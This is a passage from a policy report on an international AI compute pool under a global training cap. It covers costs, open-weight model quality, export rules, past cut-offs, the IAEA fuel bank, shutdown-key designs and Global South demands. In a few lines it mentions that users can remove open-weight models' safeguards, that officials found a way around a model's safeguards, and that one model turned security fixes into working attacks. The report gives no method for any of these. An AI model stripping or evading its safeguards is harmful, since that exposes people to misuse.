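| Cost | High if each state trains its own model | Low at first, then grows with use | Machines, security and probably a fee | Mostly machines |
| Skills needed | Engineers who can train models, and usable data | Few | Engineers who can run and guard a model | Engineers who can run a model, unless the pool does it |
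| Control over language and values | Greatest | Limited to what the owner allows | Considerable, within the licence | Considerable, but the developer's early choices remain |
| Privacy | The operator sees some records | Weakest, since requests go to the owner | Strong | Strong at home, weaker in the pool |
| Ease of withdrawal | Easy, though the state can keep models it has downloaded | Easiest | Hard, but updates can stop | Nobody can recall the model, but the pool can withdraw the chips |
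| Safety risk | Depends on screening | Lowest | Theft from any one site | Highest, since users can remove safeguards |

The last two rows involve a trade-off. An owner who can cut off a terrorist group's access to a model within minutes can do the same to a health ministry. Publishing the model's parameters prevents the owner from cutting off either one. A pool can set strict conditions for suspending a member, but it can't make a model both impossible to withdraw and easy to control.

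*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers licensed copies for an American-led partnership that would train a model jointly. Such copies look like a sensible compromise, but they suit a small group with good security better than a pool open to most of the world, because the risk of theft rises with every copy. If 40 members each had a copy, and each site had a 1% chance of a theft in any year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 33%.

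Privacy matters most for public services. Abecassis and colleagues point out that citizens can't opt out of their country's tax or health system the way a company can change its AI supplier. A government that sends medical records to a foreign model is taking a privacy risk on its citizens' behalf.

### Running a good model or training a weak one

The fixed cost of training matters less as the number of users grows. The next table divides training and inference costs by the number of daily users, based on the October 2026 rental prices and the assumptions used earlier to estimate the pool's size. It covers only chip rental.

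| Cost per daily user | 1 million users | 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, once | $1.90–2.50 | 2–3 cents |
| Running that model for a year | $5 | $5 |
| Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, once | $190–250 | $1.90–2.50 |
| Running that larger model for a year | $50 | $50 |

Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, a state with a million users would pay four or five times as much to train its own model as to run one for a year. A hundred such states could share one model and pay about $2 per user for training. Each state would still need its own share of the chips for inference.

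Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, almost any state could afford to train its own model. But by the earlier estimates of algorithmic progress, it would be one to seven years before a training run of that size could match the results of today's largest runs. Until then, most ministries would be better off with a model they could already download.

A state could run a strong model at home with less hardware than these totals might suggest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) links to an entry for Amazon Ergo, an American open-weight model, which lists 1.1 trillion parameters, with 55 billion used for each token. At one byte per parameter, the model would fill the memory of about 14 H100s. A state could just about run it on 16, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored sites. Renting them would cost about $380,000 a year. On the earlier assumptions, they could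 serve around 40,000 daily users, though probably fewer in practice because the model would leave little memory for users' requests. This would be enough for some government departments but far too little for a whole population.

Remote access can also be fairly cheap if a government pays by use. Artificial Analysis' page *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists the developer's price for the leading open-weight model as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At that price, access for a person who used 8,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens a day would cost about $13 a year. Individual subscriptions are much less affordable. Dennis and colleagues calculate that the usual $20 a month is at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries.

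Chip time is also of little use without engineers and data, a problem that Dennis and colleagues call resource interdependence. They worry that moving resources away from the leading developers could slow progress at the frontier and delay useful discoveries. This objection is weaker under a cap, because governments would already have accepted slower progress.

Companies might provide model access without a guarantee. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) notes that markets have already spread some consumer AI products very widely, although many countries still need investment in the infrastructure to run AI. But under a stock cap, companies would have a limited number of chips for inference and could sell time on them to the highest bidders. A guarantee would then matter much more to poor states than it would today.

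### What states lose if they cannot train

The main objection to promising only finished models is that users who can't train a model can't adapt, inspect or replace the one they are given. These are separate abilities, and a state can have some of them without training a large model from scratch.

Adapting a model is relatively cheap. Training Amazon Ergo on another 10 billion tokens of text in a national language would take about 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about a three-hundredth of the compute for a 10²⁴ FLOP run. This would use some 2,300 chip-hours, worth $6,300–8,200, and would fall below the MIRI draft's threshold for advance approval.

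Retraining a whole model is difficult because standard methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The job would require roughly 220 H100s at once, for half a day or a little longer. A ministry with 16 chips could run the model all year but could not retrain it this way. Other methods change only a small part of the model and need less memory, but they may not be enough to train it in a language it handles poorly. Full retraining is a good use for a pool, since few small states would buy 220 chips for such a short job.

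Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, argues that adapting open models provides most of the value for development at a fraction of the cost of training new ones. This is plausible for farming advice or translation, but the paper does not measure it. An adapted model may also retain some effects of the original developer's choices about training data and which behaviour to reward, even after further training.

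Inspecting a model is harder with remote access alone. A state can ask test questions and record the answers, but it can't examine the parameters or be sure that the owner won't change the model later. Having a copy of the parameters solves both problems, but it doesn't reveal what data the developer trained the model on. EPFL and ETH Zurich, which developed the Swiss model Apertus, published its training data and method as well as its parameters. A state would still need specialists to interpret this material.

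The objection is most convincing when a model needs replacing. A country can keep running an old model indefinitely, but it will fall behind if nobody supplies a new one. Abecassis and colleagues argue that copying the leaders is more expensive than it looks, because the whole economy has to use weaker models and the copying never ends. Their argument supports joint training by states that have the necessary engineers much more than it supports dividing a pool's chips so that every member can train a weak model alone.

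### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are now good enough to make the choice between raw compute and access to models a real one. The two leading open-weight models come from Moonshot, a Chinese company, and Amazon. Raschka measured how far they trailed closed models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index by finding the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

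| Model on 3 December 2026 | Score | Days behind |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model | 368 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo | 323 | 177 |

Kimi had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot published the model's parameters on 4 November. The gap then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model came out. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger.

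Rankings change quickly too. Kimi scored 55 in October on Artificial Analysis's other scale, the Intelligence Index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. By 4 December, Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

Other measures give somewhat longer delays. Epoch AI puts the average delay since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap across 17 benchmarks of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, even by accident if the questions are in its training data, so the private results may be a better guide to performance on new tasks.

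For a school or a tax office, a model that is four or even ten months old is probably good enough. The delay matters more in cyber defence, where the attacker may have the newer model. It also matters to companies with foreign rivals. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, observes that these models greatly reduce the cost of the tasks they can do, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

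The safety risk is rising as the gap narrows. In October 2026, a report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. A company can watch for this and block the people doing it if it offers the model only remotely, but not once they have downloaded the parameters.

### What a training cap would do to the gap

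The effect depends on where states set the cap and what they do about existing models. If they set it at the size of today's largest training runs, the leaders could no longer pull ahead by training with more compute, and open-weight developers could catch up as chips and methods improved. The remaining gap would come mostly from better data, secret training methods and how much compute each company could use to answer a question.

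The MIRI draft's much lower cap would do nearly the opposite, because it would leave today's models in use but hold back the training and research needed to match them. The gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro could last for years. After one year without new models, Kimi would be 458 days behind by Raschka's method, although the gap in scores would still be 31 points. A pool should therefore define the quality it promises by test results rather than a model's age.

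If states banned the use of existing models above the ceiling, as Miotti and Wasil's proposed treaty would, everyone would lose the strongest models, and most of today's gap between closed and open models would disappear. New models of both kinds would then be subject to the same limit.

A cap could also reduce the supply of open-weight models. States might want to prevent publication because inspectors can't track the further training of a published model. Abecassis and colleagues expect national security agencies to press for similar restrictions as open models become more dangerous. Neither Moonshot nor Amazon is obliged to provide a pool with its next model. A pool whose guarantee relied on open-weight models would need the right and the means to train one itself when companies stopped publishing theirs.

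### What governments have been promised so far

In 2026, OpenAI announced several agreements that give governments or citizens access to its models.

| Recipient | Announced terms |
|---|---|
| Malta, May | One free year of ChatGPT Plus for citizens who complete a course on AI |
| US federal, state, local and tribal governments, September | A multi-year agreement with no licence fee, normally $15 per user a month, and half-price usage |
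| Chile, November | Help with using AI in public administration, training civil servants and supporting start-ups |
| California's state and local agencies, December | No monthly fee per user and half-price usage |

OpenAI's offer to Malta reaches ordinary people, but the free access lasts only a year. The discounted American terms in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* are more useful to a public body that has to plan its budget, and OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California's public servants* describes a similar discount. However, a discount does not give a public body the right to keep using a particular model.

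Chile's memorandum is the weakest because it is non-binding and commits no investment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*). OpenAI says the partnership is supported by a US Commerce Department programme that promotes exports of American AI. This fits the argument in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences which countries receive AI's benefits.

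Some governments have access only for testing. In May 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let the US government examine new models before release, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute could test Anthropic's Mythos when apparently no EU government could. Testing access helps a government understand a model's dangers, but it doesn't let a hospital use the model to run its services.

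Wider access can also depend on a third party. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that Anthropic resumed a plan to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries after the United States lifted the export controls that had forced the company to withdraw two models in June. Germany's central bank had already warned that European governments needed to request access to protect their banks.

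Chatham House, the London think tank, recommends "informed dependence" to middle powers that choose to rely on a larger one. It advises them to get a written agreement covering access, data and the conditions for suspension, and to keep enough experts at home to evaluate foreign systems. This is also good advice for a pool's members, who would probably be in a stronger position than Chile because they would negotiate together. Abecassis and colleagues argue that joint owners would find it harder to withhold a model than a single state would, because several states would have to agree.

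### A mixed guarantee

The best guarantee for most states would probably make model access the minimum and add chip time for adaptation and research. Recent proposals point in this direction. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public computing for developing, adapting and running models, with priority for uses in the public interest and independent review of who qualifies. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) similarly proposes that countries share compute, algorithms, data and applications under controls. Neither proposal specifies how much a state should receive. A pool could promise each member:

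| Part of the guarantee | Possible promise | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Enough inference for a fifth of the population to use 10,000 tokens a day, on a model that meets an agreed standard | Public services and everyday use |
| A stored copy | The best open-weight model that members consider safe, kept in each country with 16 chips to run it | Essential services if remote access fails |
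| Adaptation | 220 chips for one week every quarter | National languages, laws and records |
| Research | Chip time awarded by competition, with some set aside for new applicants | New models, safety research and training engineers |

Keeping the adaptation promise would take about 17 chips per member, running all year. In the earlier example of a pool with 20 members and 20,000 chips, that is less than 2% of capacity. Even if the pool also kept several thousand chips for research, it could use most of its chips for inference.

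A guarantee of model access needs an agreed standard, because without one the pool could meet the guarantee with an obsolete model. Members could require that the model score at least 90% as high as the best lawful model on private tests, including tests in their own languages. Someone independent of the pool would have to run these tests.

A member with many engineers might prefer to exchange some of its inference for more chip time. The pool could allow this after a review, as long as the government did not give up its citizens' access to AI in order to build a prestigious national model. A poor state with few engineers could exchange some of its chip time for more inference.

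This arrangement would leave several problems unsolved. If the best lawful model belonged to a company, the pool would need a long-term licence, and the company could refuse or charge a very high price. Members would also disagree about the model's values. Each country could adapt the model to change the answers its own users received, but some governments would use this to censor criticism or monitor their citizens, so the pool would have to decide which changes to allow.

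Model access would not reach everyone either. Only 37% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, according to figures that Dennis and colleagues cite. According to Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025), an OpenAI representative at a UN internet forum in June 2025 suggested offering AI through WhatsApp where connections are poor. This could help people with slow connections, but it would not reach people who are offline.

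Keeping engineers is difficult too. Dennis and colleagues report that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. A pool could teach a country's engineers to adapt models, and those engineers could then move abroad. The stored copy would keep running as long as someone at home could maintain it, but every other part of the guarantee would still depend on the country hosting the pool's machines and the companies that supplied them.

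## Could a host government or chip supplier cut off access?

A pool's members would depend on machines in somebody else's country, built by somebody else's companies. At least five parties could stop the service.

| Who | What they could do | How quickly members would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | Seize the building, expel the staff or block the network | Within hours |
| State whose export rules cover the chips | Refuse new chips, limit who may use existing ones, or order a company to withdraw a model | Within hours for a model, over years for chips |
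| Maker of replacement chips and software | Stop sales, updates or repairs | Over months or years |
| Power supplier | Cut the electricity | When the backup power runs out |
| The members' own council | Suspend a member or fail to pass a budget | As fast as the voting rules allow |

One government could have several of these powers. If the facility were in Virginia and used Nvidia chips, the United States would host it, write the export rules, and regulate both the chipmaker and the power company.

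### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

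The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It argued that other public models could do the same things, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

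The same order to a pool in the United States would have barred nearly all of its users, regardless of what they used it for. They would have had no warning and no published reasons to challenge. Members with a stored copy of an open-weight model could have kept essential services running, but those relying on remote access would have waited nearly three weeks for it to return.

The next order might be more selective. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. A pool would already have a record of which state each user came from, because it would have to charge every chip-hour to someone's account. A host could therefore cut off only one member, which would probably be easier to maintain than a ban that also affected its own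 citizens.

### What the November rule could mean for Chinese users

For years, Chinese companies could lawfully rent American chips that they were not allowed to buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the US Commerce Department had held since 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows that exemption. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop people from getting around chip restrictions through data centres in third countries.

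Anyone supplying advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). More than 20 countries are on the embargo list, including China, Cuba, Iran, Libya and Sudan (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

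"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,840, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. In the 20,000-chip pool with 20 members, an equal share of 1,000 chips would put China over the limit by itself. If each member instead had 400 chips, China would stay below the limit, but China and Iran together would exceed it, assuming the rule combines the computing power of all such customers.

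A pool could hardly avoid the rule by claiming ignorance, since its list of members would be public. It also couldn't avoid the rule by spreading Chinese users over several sites, because the rule counts data centres together if they share resources and balance work as one system. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips have arrived.

Crossing the threshold would not automatically switch anything off. Data centres that already served these customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Every member of a pool could therefore lose its supply of new chips because of what one member used, which would give the others a strong reason to vote to reduce or eliminate the Chinese share.

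The rule's treatment of a pool's typical users is less clear. Morrison Foerster describes the customers as companies, while the other legal summary uses the term "entities." A pool that served Chinese universities and ministries would need to know how the rule treats them before buying any chips.

To keep Chinese users, the pool could apply for a licence, which Washington could refuse. It could also hold their use below 760 H100s, give them a separate site that shared nothing with the rest, or buy Chinese chips for them. The best solution would be an exemption in the agreement that created the cap, since China and the United States would both have to sign it anyway. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures against the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), so China would have a reason to ask for an exemption.

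Even a pool without Chinese users could have trouble getting chips. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because American officials think buyers there are unusually likely to pass them on. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, so an American cloud company could equip a data centre in São Paulo more easily than an international pool could.

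The government adopted all this three days after releasing the text, without advance notice or consultation. A guarantee based on current export law could end just as quickly.

### How Russia and Switzerland lost access, and what they kept

Russia worked with CERN under a cooperation agreement, not as a full member. The agreement renewed automatically every five years unless one side gave notice. After Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN's members decided not to renew it, and it ended on 30 November 2024. About 500 scientists at Russian institutes could no longer take part in CERN's work, although CERN kept a separate agreement with an international physics institute near Moscow.

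Russia is still a member of ITER, the international fusion project, despite its invasion of Ukraine and even though many European governments help pay for the project. Russia had signed ITER's founding treaty, and Russian factories were making parts that the reactor needed, including one of the large ring-shaped magnets. Removing Russia would have been legally difficult and would have delayed the other members.

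Switzerland lost its place in EuroHPC over a dispute that had nothing to do with war or computing. In 2021, it broke off talks with the EU on a broad treaty about their relationship, and the EU then shut it out of several research and digital programmes. Switzerland had already paid for part of LUMI, the supercomputer in Finland, and its researchers kept their time on that machine. An agreement signed in November 2025 let Switzerland back into most of the programmes.

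The three cases suggest that access is safest when a state is a full member, owns part of the machine, or supplies something the others need. A poor member of a compute pool would probably have only its membership. It should therefore avoid any arrangement that lapses unless the others renew it, because letting an agreement expire is much easier than expelling a member. The Swiss case also shows that the pool needs a rule barring members from suspending access over unrelated disputes.

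### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The closest existing model for a guarantee against political cut-offs is a bank of low-enriched uranium, the material for most reactor fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, owns the uranium, and Kazakhstan hosts it at a metal plant in Oskemen. The bank is a last resort for states that cannot buy uranium on the market, for example because a supplier has stopped sales for political reasons.

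The IAEA releases uranium only if all of these conditions hold:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant.
- The state cannot get uranium from the market, another government or anyone else.
- The IAEA's latest report on the state found no diversion of declared nuclear material.
- The agency's board is not considering any problem with inspections there.
- The state has an agreement that opens its nuclear activities to full inspection.

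The state must also pay the full cost of restocking the bank. It may use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor, and may not enrich it further or pass it on without permission. The IAEA's director general decides whether a request meets the criteria and keeps the board informed, so the state does not have to win a vote.

The bank holds only 90 tonnes, enough to fill one typical large reactor or refuel it three times. Rauf (2015), who had coordinated the IAEA's work on fuel supply, wrote that the market then provided more than 380 refuellings a year. Donors gave $150 million, which should cover 20 years of operation, according to NucNet. A third came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation, with money from the investor Warren Buffett.

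The IAEA's low-enriched uranium bank opened in December 2019. The Astana Times' undated article *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that nobody had asked for any uranium. The bank's supporters say it can succeed without a customer, because its existence may persuade a state not to build an enrichment plant. That is plausible, but without a customer, nobody knows whether the bank would deliver in a real crisis.

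#### Why some developing states distrusted it

Enrichment plants can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, and the fuel bank's American supporters wanted fewer countries to build them. Some early proposals would have required states to give up enrichment to receive fuel. Many developing countries saw this as an attempt to take away their right to peaceful nuclear technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

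In 2009, the IAEA's board approved a similar reserve in Russia, but Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela voted against it. According to Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*, states that withheld support feared the reserve would erode their treaty rights.

The board approved the IAEA's own bank a year later by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. By then, supporters had spent months lobbying, the board's membership had changed, and the plan promised that receiving fuel "shall not require giving up the right" to a national fuel industry. Horner reported in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* that suspicion still persisted.

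A compute pool under a cap could not come with the same promise, because the cap would limit what states could build. States would therefore have more reason to distrust the pool than critics had to distrust the fuel bank, and they would need stronger protection against losing access.

#### What a pool could copy

Letting an official release supplies under fixed criteria is worth copying. A pool could reserve 2,000 chips for members whose other sources of computing had failed, and its director could grant time on them without a vote. But the condition about inspection problems would need changing so that only a proven violation disqualifies a member. Otherwise, a rival could block a request by getting the council to consider a complaint.

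The IAEA also faced governments that wanted a veto over where uranium from their countries went, even after the agency had bought it. The agency's staff objected that the guarantee would not be credible if a supplier could still refuse. Rauf concluded that the agency should buy only from sources that accepted its rules in place of their own. The November chip rule is the same kind of condition, because it applies to American chips wherever they go. A pool would need chip-exporting states to agree in advance that its screening was sufficient.

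The fuel bank model works less well for the chips themselves, because a stored chip loses much of its value in four years, while uranium keeps for many. A state that receives uranium also needs a company to turn it into fuel rods, and some critics wanted the bank to provide those too. Similarly, a ministry that received chips would still need working software and a good AI model.

### Which protections would work?

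| Protection | What it could prevent | What it would not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty immunity for the site | Searches, lawsuits and seizures by a host that keeps its word | Seizure by a host that breaks the treaty, or a halt in chip supplies |
| Several hosts | The loss of all service when one host or power company fails | Export rules or a supplier's decision that affect every site |
| A prepaid stock of chips | A gap in service during a short embargo | A long embargo, or the loss of software support |
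| Shared shutdown control | One state or official suspending a member alone | A power cut, or a decision by enough keyholders acting together |
| Compensation and arbitration | Cut-offs that are not worth the cost to whoever orders them | Cut-offs that a large power considers vital to its security |

**Treaty immunity** would make the site legally independent of its host. In Kazakhstan, the uranium is under the IAEA's jurisdiction, and the plant's technical staff need permission to enter the store except in an emergency. Kazakhstan is landlocked and depends on Russia to carry its nuclear cargo overland, and Russia agreed not to interfere with these shipments. A compute pool in a landlocked country would benefit from similar promises from the countries its data cables crossed.

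Agreements with host governments take time to negotiate and can end. The IAEA and Kazakhstan needed almost three and a half years to negotiate the one for their low-enriched uranium (LEU) bank, which is nearly the useful life of a chip. It renews every ten years unless either side terminates it, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The IAEA LEU Bank*. A pool should require at least four years' notice of termination, so that it could use its current chips for the rest of their useful life while building elsewhere.

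**Several hosts** would protect members even from a government that ignored its promises, provided the pool had spare capacity. Suppose the pool guarantees 15,000 chips and wants to be able to lose any one site:

| Number of equal sites | Chips needed in total | Spare chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| 3 | 22,500 | 7,500 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| 6 | 18,000 | 3,000 |

The spare chips could do research that the pool would suspend in an emergency, though they would still count towards a stock cap. Four sites seem a reasonable compromise, since more would add buildings and staff while saving few chips. Finding hosts might be difficult, because Kazakhstan was the only country that offered to host the fuel bank.

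Separate sites are also the best defence against a power cut. Including cooling, 20,000 H100s would draw roughly 30 megawatts, and running them on diesel generators for a month would take nearly 6 million litres of fuel.

A prepaid stock of chips would help if a supplier stopped deliveries and the pool gradually lost capacity. A pool that had 20,000 chips and replaced a quarter of them every year would have 15,000 working chips one year after deliveries stopped and 10,000 after two. A reserve of 5,000 would postpone the decline by a year and, at Colossus's cost per chip, would cost about $165 million, slightly more than the entire fuel bank.

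The pool should install new chips immediately and keep older ones in reserve, to avoid buying hardware that becomes outdated in storage. It could also buy from chipmakers in two countries, although its engineers would then have to support two sets of software. It could require each chipmaker to deposit its source code with a third party, which would release the code if the chipmaker stopped providing updates.

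**Shared shutdown control** would divide the technical power to suspend a user or stop the machines among several states. If five states each held a key and a shutdown required three keys, no state could shut the facility down alone. MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI also includes kill switches.

The design must not require keys to keep the service running. If the machines needed four of the five keys every month to continue, any two states could stop them by not supplying their keys. The one exception should be for emergencies, when a single keyholder could pause a dangerous job for, say, 48 hours. The job would then resume unless two other keyholders agreed to stop it. A host that controlled the building's electricity could still shut the machines down.

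**Compensation and arbitration** work best against small abuses. A member that lost 1,000 chips for 19 days, about as long as the June suspension, would lose 456,000 chip-hours, worth $1.25 million at October's rental price. That is too little to deter the United States or China from anything they cared about. The suspension would also end before most arbitrators had held a hearing.

Replacing a member's lost computing hours would help it more than paying compensation. The pool could require its other sites to provide the hours within a few days and bill the state that caused the loss. Each host could pay a deposit into an account abroad when it joined, so the pool would not have to collect from a government that had just broken its promise.

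## Would a pool meet the demands of the Global South or prolong dependence?

Guarantees against a cut-off matter only if the pool supplies something its poorer members want. Governments and officials from the Global South have asked for computing, but also for ownership, skills, money and a say in the rules. A pool could meet some of these demands, but the global cap would conflict with at least one other.

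### What developing countries have asked for

The Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024, includes the goal of helping developing countries to "access, develop, use and govern" AI systems, according to ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*. These abilities are separate, since a clinic that sends questions to a model in a foreign data centre uses AI but has no part in developing or governing it.

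Saurabh Garg, an Indian official who had chaired a working group on AI resources with Kenya and Egypt, made a similar distinction at the AI summit in India in February 2026. He reported that most countries wanted "agency in AI" as well as access, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). He wanted AI systems to reflect each country's priorities, languages and social conditions.

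The chair's statement at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 also called for action on unequal access to resources and power, according to the Henan government's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026). At the same conference, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported, and Cameroon's telecommunications minister warned that global governance must not marginalise developing countries, according to Fudan University's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026).

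African speakers and organisers have been more specific about ownership and money. The organisers of an October 2026 conference on shared computing in Abuja listed locally owned infrastructure as a priority, according to EconoTimes' *Premium Times Reports Palfrey Urged Africa to Tie AI Spending* (2026). In November, Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the African Development Bank, proposed a $10 billion African technology fund to anchor a wider $50 billion, according to Whitehead's *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (2026).

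Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said in Shanghai that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). He thought countries first had to be able to seize the opportunities AI offered. This demand is harder to reconcile with a cap, because a cap would limit states that had barely started.

| Demand | What a pool could offer | What it would leave unmet |
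|---|---|---|
| Access | A guaranteed minimum of chip time or model use | The needs of people without electricity or an internet connection |
| Ownership | A share in the whole facility | Machines at home, unless the member hosts a site |
| Skills | Training and practice on large machines | Jobs that keep engineers in the country |
| Finance | Cheaper borrowing and lower costs per user | Money for power lines, schools and local businesses |
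| A say in the rules | A vote on how the pool works | A vote on the cap itself |
| Freedom to develop | Some of the computing that the cap would rule out at home | The right to build without a limit |

The Shanghai statements should be read with some caution, because China hosted the conference and used it to launch its own AI organisation, which gave speakers a reason to emphasise themes that suited the host. It is less clear what governments would give up to have these demands met, and negotiations over a cap would depend on that.

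### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine states signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. It is independent of the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). Eight more states soon joined, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China. SESEC lists 16 members in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Its list includes Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Russia and South Africa, but not India, Nigeria or Egypt.

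The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November. China was the first of the then 38 founding members to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

The law professor Magliveras describes the agreement article by article. WAICO may work only on civilian AI. Its functions are to:

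- match supply with demand among members
- help members build AI skills and institutions
- coordinate strategies, rules and technical standards
- support joint science and open-source development
- promote global governance in line with the UN's work
- cooperate with other international organisations.

None of these functions entitles a member to any compute. The matching platform comes closest, since a country with spare chips could offer them there. WAICO would then be a broker like the Swiss-backed ICAIN network, and a state would get nothing if nobody wanted to meet its request.

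China made more concrete offers of its own at the conference. According to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026), over five years it will provide 5,000 places on training courses and seminars for developing countries, set up AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union, and help 30 countries use its weather-warning system. If all the training places went to WAICO's other 37 founding members, each would get about 27 a year.

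A separate Chinese action plan does list "inclusive access to AI computing power" among eight initiatives, according to Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026), but the announcement gives no amount. The plan does not name WAICO, although the consultancy Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) describes it as "unmistakably the new body's to-do list". Until China says how much computing power it will provide, a government such as Zambia's could not plan a training run around the offer.

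WAICO's members will pay annual contributions based on the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has a special class for the least developed countries. The Council, WAICO's governing body, can take members' ability to pay into account. WAICO can also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments if the Council approves, and it can earn revenue from joint projects. These sources could one day fund a data centre, but they also give a rich donor a way to gain influence.

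#### How many votes would it take?

The Council first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of all members must attend. Magliveras calculates that 13 of the 29 original signatories could carry a decision. But the quorum is 20, and 13 votes out of 20 is 65%, so the minimum is 14 if everyone present votes.

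| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends | Votes needed if everyone attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras also worries that a single state could decide for a three-member WAICO. One vote out of two is only half, so this could happen only if the other member abstained and the Council, like many international organisations, did not count abstentions as votes. Not counting abstentions would also lower the other minimums.

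The formal rules therefore give China no more power than Lesotho. In practice, China provides the headquarters and is by far the strongest member in AI, so its influence will probably be much greater than one vote in 38.

WAICO asks for very little in return. Joining will not put "unnecessary" limits on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others, according to the state broadcaster CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). A pool under a cap would ask its members to accept a limit and let inspectors check compliance. Governments could belong to both, but they would compare the terms. A few training places would not persuade many of them to give up the right to build.

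### The UN's proposed fund

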